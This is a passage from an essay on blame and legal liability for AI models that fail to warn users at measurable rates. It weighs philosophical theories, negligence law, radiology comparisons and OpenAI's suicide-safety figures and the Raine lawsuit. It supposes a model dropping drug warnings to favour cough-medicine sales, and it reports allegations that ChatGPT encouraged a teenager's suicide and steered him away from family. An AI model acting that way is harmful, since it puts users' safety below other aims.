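Chalmers's quasi-beliefs suggest a less demanding idea, which is that a model might quasi-care about something if it has a stable priority that explains how it trades one thing off against another. A tester could look for such priorities by changing what competes with the warning. Suppose the company also sells the cough medicine, and the misses rise from 4 in 1,000 to 200 in 1,000 when the model's instructions mention this. A priority for sales then plausibly helps to explain most of those misses, which would be more like John's walking out than like Krishani's collision. If the misses stay at about 4 in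 1,000 whatever the tester changes, they look more like Fei's errors.

This test needs many runs when errors are rare. The tester would need nearly 6,000 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Even a clear result wouldn't settle every case. About four of the 200 misses would probably have happened without any mention of sales, and the tester couldn't tell from the totals which ones they were.

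A tendency can also help to cause a miss without being a priority. Training might have given the model a tendency towards short answers, which occasionally leads it to leave out a warning. Fei's habit of reading words helps to cause her errors, but nobody would say that she cares about reading the word "red". To tell a habit from a priority, a tester could instruct the model to put safety before brevity. This should weaken a mere habit, but if the model kept sacrificing warnings for brevity, the tendency would look more like a priority.

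Caring also comes in degrees, which complicates even the human case. Since rewards reduce errors on the Stroop task, an ordinary participant presumably makes some of her errors because she doesn't care enough to concentrate harder. Sripada avoids this problem by stipulating that Fei is doing her best, but we can't stipulate that about a model. If its misses became rarer when a prompt said that the user's life was at stake, the original four might have shown too little concern for her, or the prompt might simply have made the danger easier to notice.

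### Blame for slips

Other philosophers think capable agents can be blameworthy for slips even when they care as much as they should. Sripada credits Santiago Amaya with drawing attention to slips, which Amaya understands as intentional actions that don't match what the agent preferred to do at the time. Sripada also reports that critics have accused reasons-responsiveness theories of being too lenient about forgetting and similar failures, the opposite of his own charge. Samuel Murray defends these theories by arguing that they can explain why people are responsible for failures of vigilance.

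Capacitarians hold that a person is to blame for failing to notice something only if she had the capacity to notice it, ought to have noticed it, and had a fair opportunity to do so. Sifferd and Fagan (2021), in *Author's Reply*, similarly follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in understanding negligence as a failure to exercise a capacity one has. On this view, a pharmacist who checks 1,000 prescriptions and overlooks four dangerous ones can be to blame for all four errors, because her reliability shows that she could have caught them.

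Many theorists hold that a wrong act is blameworthy only if it expresses ill will, which includes insufficient concern for other people. Ayars (2021), in *Blaming for Unreasonableness*, argues that people can be accountable without ill will. In her example, Marie has to decide whether to close an old bridge during a stress test. The evidence that it should close is extremely clear, and her training makes her fully capable of concluding this, but she doesn't. The bridge collapses and kills a pedestrian. Marie may care about safety as much as anyone, yet it is hard to tell the pedestrian's family that nobody can fairly blame her.

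A valuationist can try to explain this reaction away. In ordinary life we rarely know why someone slipped, and forgetting is often a sign of not caring. People who forget a friend's birthday usually remember the things that matter more to them. So we may still suspect a lack of concern even when a philosopher tells us to assume there was none.

That explanation works better for birthdays than for Marie, who reasoned badly from evidence in front of her. Krishani's case differs from both, because she saw the pedestrian and failed only to react in time. People generally excuse a slow reaction more readily than a failure to think of something obvious. So intuitions about the drugged driver may not apply to oversights, and a missed drug warning is usually an oversight.

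Capacitarians have their own difficulty with Fei, because she meets all their conditions for blame. She ought to name the colour, she is very good at it and she has a fair opportunity on every trial. They could say that she is only very slightly blameworthy, since little depends on any one answer. Or they could say that a fair opportunity has to include something she could reasonably have done to prevent the error. If she was already concentrating as hard as she could, it is difficult to say what that would have been.

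If the person could have taken precautions beforehand, any blame may instead be derivative, like that of the pilot who didn't know the gust lock was engaged. A pharmacist who knows that she overlooks four dangerous prescriptions in 1,000 could ask a colleague to check her work, and we could blame her for not asking even if we excuse the slips.

The company that runs the phenelzine model can take precautions much more easily than Fei can. It could draw two independent samples for each question and pass on a warning if either contains one. The chance that both would miss the danger is 0.004², or about 1 in 60,000. Among 1,000 such users, the chance that at least one gets no warning would fall from 98 per cent to under 2 per cent, though the method would require more computing and produce more false alarms. The company therefore can't claim, as Fei can, that it was powerless to prevent rare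 errors.

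## How failure rates change the degree of blame

The measured value of p can affect blame for an answer that omits the warning in three ways. First, it is evidence of ability, since a model that warns 70 times in 100 probably had a good chance of warning in each of the other 30 runs. Second, it may show how difficult the warning was, and people usually blame an agent less for failing at something difficult. Third, anyone who knows the figure, such as the company that measured it, knows roughly how many users will get no warning, and so may have a duty to take precautions.

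These considerations can conflict. If p rises from 0.7 to 0.996, we have more evidence that the model could have warned and less reason to think that warning was difficult, so a miss seems more blameworthy. But a miss also starts to look like one of Fei's unavoidable slips, and the company has less risk left to reduce.

### Two broken promises

Most theories of responsibility set only a minimum that an agent must meet to be responsible at all. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) adds an account of degrees. In its example, Marcia promises to collect a friend from the airport but doesn't come because she is depressed and has trouble getting off the couch. Thomas later breaks the same promise because one of his favourite films is on television. Thomas seems more blameworthy, even though both know they ought to go and both pass Fischer and Ravizza's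 test, since either would have left home to escape a fire or to collect a million dollars.

Coates and Swenson explain this by asking how different things would have had to be for each of them to act on a good reason to go. Thomas would have gone if he had felt slightly less lazy or if a duller film had been on. For Marcia, it might have taken the fire or the million dollars. The nearest possible situation in which she responds to such a reason is therefore further from the actual one than his is. Coates and Swenson say this distance makes keeping the promise more difficult for her, and the greater it is, the less blame she deserves.

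This distance is hard to measure for a language model. Suppose that, in the earlier example with four opening words, the word that never led to a warning was assigned the random numbers from 0 to 0.30. A silent run that drew 0.29 came within 0.01 of a warning, while one that drew 0.05 was 0.25 away. Blaming the first run more would be absurd, because the decoder could have arranged the words in any order.

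If we instead treat every change of seed as equally small, the nearest run with a warning is just as close for a model that warns in one of 1,000 runs as for one that warns in 700. Blame would then jump as soon as p rose above zero and stay level. To make blame rise steadily with p, we have to count how many nearby runs contain a warning. Storrs-Fox raises a possibility of this kind when he suggests that people may be less responsible for what they did the more fallible their ability to do otherwise was.

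Coates and Swenson's second measure is how well an agent recognises reasons. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a shop. Both would have walked away if they had noticed a security camera, so they are equally close to doing otherwise. Coates and Swenson still consider Alexandra less blameworthy, because teenagers recognise a narrower range of moral reasons and apply them less consistently. They illustrate inconsistency with a man who thinks $1,000 is too much for a Super Bowl ticket but doesn't think $1,001 is, which shows that he hasn't really grasped why the price matters.

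A success rate on one question can't show whether a model responds consistently to similar questions. If a model warns about phenelzine 70 per cent of the time at one dose of dextromethorphan but never at a slightly higher dose, the 70 per cent rate overstates how well it recognises the reason to warn. By this measure, the inconsistency would make the model less culpable but give the company more cause for concern.

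Coates and Swenson recognise an objection to this measure. A bigot may fail to see any reason to treat people equally, and many of us would blame him more for that, not less. A model's low success rate could similarly come from a priority it shouldn't have, such as selling cough medicine. If so, it would be odd to count the low rate in the model's favour.

### Difficulty and bad luck

Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, also connects degrees of blame with how hard it is to act well. Acting well can be hard because it takes great effort or requires a sacrifice. Both differ from a low probability of success. For example, winning a lottery is very improbable, but buying the ticket takes no effort.

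A model that warns in 30 per cent of its samples doesn't obviously work harder in those samples than in the rest. We can, however, measure the work somebody would need to do to make a warning nearly certain. If each sample is independent, the number of samples needed for a 99 per cent chance of at least one warning is:

| Success rate | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 99.6% | 1 |
| 70% | 4 |
| 30% | 13 |
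| 0.1% | 4,603 |

This gives a clear sense in which warning is harder for some models than for others. But the company does the extra sampling, since a single run can't resample itself. The difficulty therefore matters more for what we can reasonably ask of the company than for how culpable the silent run is.

Another approach considers why the agent actually failed. In *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, Kaiserman (2020) proposes that an action is free to the extent that the agent was sensitive to reasons in performing it. He has since developed this into the view that people are responsible for an action to the degree that reasons for it, and the absence of reasons against it, helped cause it. In one of his examples, a child who resists a marshmallow to get two later deserves only partial credit, because the child would have given in if the time of day or the marshmallow's colour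 had been different.

On this view, the model could be less to blame for a miss the higher p is. Nearly everything about a model with p = 0.996 favours a warning, so a miss results from an unusual draw. A model with p = 0.3 is more likely to stay silent than to warn. If its tendency towards silence comes from a bad reason, such as protecting sales, that reason contributes a good deal to the miss. If the tendency comes from a mere habit of writing short answers, p makes little difference to blame, because the habit isn't a response to a reason.

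Coates and Swenson's approach, once we count nearby runs, makes a rare miss highly blameworthy, whereas Kaiserman's may largely excuse it. I doubt that a success rate can settle which is right, because the two approaches differ on whether blame depends on what the agent could have done or on what led it to act as it did.

Part of the disagreement may come from confusing blame for one miss with blame for a whole record. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that blame for a miss is exactly proportional to p. A run misses with probability 1 − p, so the average blame per run is:

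p(1 − p)

Overall blame, p(1 − p), is highest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. It is 0.21 at p = 0.7 and about 0.004 at p = 0.996. The better model therefore deserves more blame for each miss but only about a fiftieth as much overall. That may explain some of our sympathy for Fei, whose record is excellent. But it doesn't answer Sripada, who thought it wrong to hold her responsible for any of the four errors.

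### How negligence law treats lapses

Courts have long dealt with careful people who fail at a predictable rate. *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents* (Cooter and Porat, 2014) describes a hypothetical motorist driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles on a road with a speed limit of 70 miles per hour. He aims for 65, but his speed drifts. Near the end of the trip, he has an accident at 73 that he would have avoided at 70.

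According to Cooter and Porat, a driver can't choose an exact speed. He draws one from a probability distribution, and he can only change the distribution, for example by checking the speedometer or stopping for coffee. They call his care at the moment of the accident *first-order precaution*, and anything that changes the odds or the consequences of a lapse *second-order precaution*. This describes a language model almost literally, since each answer is drawn from a probability distribution, and the company's tests, instructions and temperature setting are second-order precautions.

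American courts usually hold the driver liable for his lapse even if he took every reasonable second-order precaution. Cooter and Porat propose a *lapse defence*, which we can write with x₁ for first-order precaution, x₂ for second-order precaution and an asterisk for the legal standard:

- Usual rule: the injurer is liable if x₁ < x₁*.
- With the defence: the injurer is liable only if x₁ < x₁* and x₂ < x₂*.

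They offer a moral argument for this defence as well as an economic one. Someone who lapses no more often than other reasonable people is arguably no worse than those whose lapses didn't happen to hurt anyone. The defence would also encourage people to keep records of their precautions, because they would need those records in court. An AI company could easily keep such records, including its test results and the number of samples it drew for each answer.

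Courts already allow something like the defence in some cases. If a driver meets a sudden emergency that he didn't cause, courts expect less of him than of someone with time to think. They are also reluctant to second-guess a doctor who prepared properly before deciding. In *Powell v. Kleinman*, a patient sued over a delayed diagnosis of a spinal injury. The California court wouldn't hold the doctors liable for deciding that early tests were unnecessary, but said they could be liable for deciding on an MRI scan and then failing to carry it out.

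By analogy, the four phenelzine runs in which the model considered the interaction but reached the wrong conclusion look like errors of judgment. The 20 runs in which it never considered interactions look more like the forgotten scan, at least if the company had instructed the model to check for them, because otherwise it had no plan to forget.

The legal scholar Mark Grady has spent decades studying why people who know what to do still fail to do it. In *Why Are People Negligent?* (1988), he argued that new technology can produce more negligence by giving people more precautions to repeat, and so more chances to miss one. *The American Negligence Rule* (Grady, 2019) calls a precaution *durable* if it lasts a long time after a single investment, like a fire escape, and *nondurable* if people have to keep repeating it, like checking that the fire escape still works.

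Grady also distinguishes a bad plan from a failure to carry out a good one. A surgeon who never counts sponges before closing a patient has a bad plan, and a court would very probably find her in breach of her duty. A surgeon who always counts them but once gets the total wrong has made what he calls a *compliance error*, and a jury may either hold her liable or forgive her. Grady found that American courts have let juries forgive surgeons who left sponges in patients, pharmacists who dispensed the wrong drug and drivers who ran into the car in front. In *Minnegren v. Nozar*, a driver who had gone through a stop sign told the court that he was "only human", and the jury found in his favour.

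Juries have much less freedom when someone deliberately takes a large risk. Grady's examples include a supermarket that stored heavy trolleys on top of a freezer and a pilot who didn't check his fuel gauge for several hours. In both cases the court found the defendant negligent without leaving the question to the jury.

A company's choice to draw one sample per answer is a plan in Grady's sense. Once an engineer programs the system to draw several, it does so for every user without anyone having to remember. Redrawing is therefore more like installing a fire escape than counting sponges during surgery, and a company that omits it can't use human forgetfulness as an excuse.

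### Whether a court should hear the error rate

According to Grady, courts rarely admit evidence of how often a surgeon forgets sponges when a jury is deciding whether she is liable for forgetting one. Courts say the evidence could prejudice the jury, and Grady thinks they are worried about small and unlucky samples. A surgeon who has left two sponges behind in a long career may be better than her colleagues, but a jury that hears about both might drive her out of the profession.

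This worry carries much less weight for a model, because engineers can run the same prompt thousands of times under controlled conditions, so the sample needn't be small. Courts also admit similar evidence. Grady describes a case in which the court let the jury hear that other people had tripped on the same cement divider in a supermarket car park. Those accidents were evidence of a lasting hazard, as a model's 30 per cent miss rate is, whereas a surgeon's earlier mistakes mainly affect her reputation.

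Product law goes further, as Cooter and Porat's account of exploding soft-drink bottles shows. American courts once required an injured consumer to prove that the manufacturer's quality control was unreasonable. Later, courts presumed negligence in many such cases unless the manufacturer could show that its quality control was good. Most now hold the manufacturer liable for a defective bottle even if its quality control was excellent. If courts treated an answer that omits the warning like a defective bottle, p would affect how many claims the company faced, but not whether it was liable. But it is debatable whether an answer is a product, and a miss that occurs in 30 per cent of runs might be better described as a design defect.

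Liability of this kind needn't imply much blame. In *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, Waldron (1995) asks whether it is fair to make careless people pay for the harm they cause, even when insurance reduces what they pay themselves. His drivers, Fate and Fortune, each glance at a shop window for a moment. Fate hits a motorcyclist, who will need a wheelchair for the rest of his life, and Fortune hits nobody. Even if we set aside the luck that separates them, a brief glance seems far too small a fault to deserve a bill for a lifetime of care. But the motorcyclist still needs the money, so how much he should receive is a separate question from how much blame Fate deserves. An AI company might likewise owe a user full compensation for a failure to warn that reflected only a slight fault.

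### Radiologists and mock jurors

Radiology is a good comparison for missed warnings because others can look at the scan again and see what the radiologist overlooked. Researchers have found since the 1940s that radiologists miss roughly 30 per cent of abnormalities, though estimates of the error rate in everyday practice are about 3 to 5 per cent. Much of the difference arises because most everyday scans are normal. If 12 scans in 100 show an abnormality and a radiologist misses 30 per cent of those, she is wrong about 3.6 per cent of her scans, assuming no false alarms.

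The radiologist Leonard Berlin (2007), in *Radiologic Errors and Malpractice*, separates error from malpractice. A radiologist commits malpractice only if she falls below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonable colleague would have done, and missing an abnormality doesn't prove that she did. The distinction is hard for jurors to apply because a faint shadow looks obvious once somebody has pointed it out.

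An average error rate doesn't help them much either. It would be more useful to show the same scan to 100 competent radiologists who didn't know the outcome. If only 30 of them saw the abnormality, the defendant's miss was probably reasonable. If 98 saw it, she has more to explain, but she may still have looked carefully and made the kind of slip they all make occasionally.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how information about an AI system affects such judgments. They asked 1,334 American adults, acting as mock jurors, to read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In one version there was no AI. In the others, an AI system had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some participants also learned the system's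 error rate.

In the brain-bleed case, about 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, 73 per cent when the AI had found the bleed, and 50 per cent when it had missed it. The 73 per cent fell to 49 when participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, and the 50 per cent fell to 34 when they learned that only 1 per cent of its all-clears were wrong. The drops were smaller in the lung-cancer case, from 79 to 73 per cent when the AI had found the cancer and from 64 to 56 per cent when it had missed it.

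The mock jurors seem to have used the AI's error rate as a measure of difficulty. If a system that is rarely wrong also missed the bleed, the bleed was presumably hard to see. But this inference is weaker than it looks, because the proportion of all-clears that are wrong depends on how rare the condition is. Suppose 3 scans in 100 show a bleed, and the AI misses 30 per cent of the bleeds and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the normal scans. Out of 100 scans, it wrongly clears 0.9 and correctly clears about 92, so only about 1 per cent of its all-clears are wrong even though it misses 30 per cent of bleeds. A jury that hears the 1 per cent figure should therefore also hear the 30 per cent figure.

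The experiment was about blame for a doctor, and its participants read short descriptions instead of sitting through a trial, so it doesn't show how jurors would treat the AI's developer. Jurors might take a low error rate as a sign that the system was well made, which would help the developer, or that the miss was avoidable, which would hurt it.

### Drawing more than once

A company can sample the model several times before the user sees anything. If p = 0.7 and the samples are independent, as with the even model, at least one of five contains a warning 99.8 per cent of the time. However, the false-alarm rate also rises, from 5 per cent for a single sample to about 23 per cent for five.

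The company doesn't have to pass on every warning. It could require two of the samples to agree:

| Rule | Dangerous combination: user gets a warning | Safe combination: user gets a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| Five samples, at least one warns | 99.8% | 22.6% |
| Five samples, at least two warn | 96.9% | 2.3% |
| Five samples, at least three warn | 83.7% | 0.1% |

Requiring two warnings out of five samples is better on both counts than relying on a single sample. The company would need a reliable way to recognise a warning, but that is usually easier than discovering the danger.

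These figures hold only if every dangerous item has the same success rate. Redrawing doesn't help when a model misses the same items every time, as the patchy model does. It may also fail to remove false alarms, if the model always warns about a few particular safe combinations. To catch the missed dangers, the company would need another method, such as software that looks up each pair of drugs in a database of interactions.

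Whether a company is negligent for not redrawing depends on costs as well. Legal economists often use the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, which requires a precaution if it would cost less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose that one question in 100 involves a dangerous combination, a missed warning causes an average of $200 of harm, a false alarm costs the user $1 of trouble and each sample costs the company one cent. All these figures are invented. If the company passes on a warning whenever any sample contains one, each further sample has the following value per question:

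| Extra sample | Harm prevented | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 42 cents | 6 cents |
| Third | 13 cents | 5 cents |
| Fourth | 4 cents | 5 cents |
| Fifth | 1 cent | 5 cents |

For example, out of every 100 dangerous questions, the second sample adds a warning on 21 that the first missed. That is worth 0.21 × 0.01 × $200, or 42 cents a question. By this standard, the company should draw three samples under this rule. It would be negligent if it drew only one, but not if it skipped the fifth, even though a fifth sample would occasionally save someone.

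The failure rate affects blame differently for a single run of the model and for the person who decided to run it only once. A run that gave no warning had no chance to try again, but a person who knew the rate could easily have prevented most of the misses by running the model more than once, and could have foreseen them without knowing which users they would affect. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) similarly argues that blaming one person for a hospital error leaves in place the conditions that contributed to it, so the same error is likely to happen again. Likewise, blaming a single answer would not change how often the model fails to warn.

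Several parties may share the blame. If an engineer measured p and reported it, and a manager then approved the release with one draw, the manager is more to blame. If nobody measured p, ignorance doesn't excuse the company, because 100 test runs would have cost it a dollar at the price above. If a hospital bought the system relying on the developer's assurances, its share of the blame depends on whether it had reason to doubt them.

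Failure rates also affect whether the missing precaution made a difference to a particular user. Civil courts usually ask whether the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If the 70 per cent model gave a user an answer without a warning, a second independent sample would have had a 70 per cent chance of including one, so she can meet this test. If p were 0.4, the chance would have been only 40 per cent and she would fail the test, so a company could escape liability because its model gave warnings less often.

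Her lawyer could reply that the company should have drawn more samples. Four more at p = 0.4 would have included at least one warning 87 per cent of the time. Another remedy is to give up all-or-nothing liability. Kaiserman (2017) argues in *Partial Liability* that defendants should be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss. If we measured that contribution by the chance that a second sample would have helped, the first company would pay 70 per cent of the loss and the second 40 per cent. This removes the sudden drop to zero, but the company with the worse model still pays less for each user it fails, though it would have twice as many users to pay because its model misses the danger in 60 per cent of runs instead of 30.

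### OpenAI's figures and the Raine case

OpenAI has published figures on a much more serious kind of failure. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it reported testing its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated system scored an updated version of GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, as behaving the way the company wanted in 91 per cent of them, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

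The failure rate among all of those people in ordinary use should be lower than 9 per cent, because OpenAI chose test conversations that its models tended to handle badly. The average doesn't show whether the model fails occasionally in many conversations or always in the same few. If the failures are occasional, OpenAI could reduce them by generating several answers and using a scoring system like the one in its test to pick a safe one, though the scoring system would make mistakes too. If the model always fails in the same conversations, generating more answers wouldn't help, and OpenAI would have to retrain it or pass those conversations to a different system.

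The figures show that by October 2025 OpenAI knew its newest model still fell short in some of these conversations, but they can't show what it knew earlier. That earlier knowledge matters for the best-known lawsuit on the subject, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed against OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, after their son Adam died by suicide that April, aged 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from turning to his family, and that OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content without anyone stepping in.

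OpenAI denied responsibility in its response that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safety measures, and that his full chat history showed ChatGPT hadn't caused his death. The complaint and OpenAI's response are each one side's account, not a court's findings.

If the count of 100 is right, it supports the view that ChatGPT could recognise that Adam was in danger. That makes any harmful answers look more like lapses than a stable gap in ability, which would make the system more culpable if it could be culpable at all. The count is weaker evidence that OpenAI took reasonable precautions. It isn't a success rate, because it doesn't include the number of messages that called for such a response. Dividing it by the 377 flagged messages wouldn't give a success rate either, since the two numbers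 measure different things.

A warning about drugs also works differently from support in a long conversation. The phenelzine user needs one warning, so it makes sense to ask whether at least one of several samples contains it. For someone in a crisis, every answer has to be safe, because a good answer doesn't cancel a harmful one. If a model responds safely 99 per cent of the time and its answers are independent, it has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of answering 300 such messages without a failure. It would also direct the user to help many times during those messages.

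The answers in a conversation aren't independent, though, because the model's input includes everything that came before. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention their intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. A success rate measured in short conversations would understate the risk to people who talk to the system most. How much OpenAI is to blame for that risk in Adam's case depends on when it learned of the problem and what it could have done about it before April 2025.
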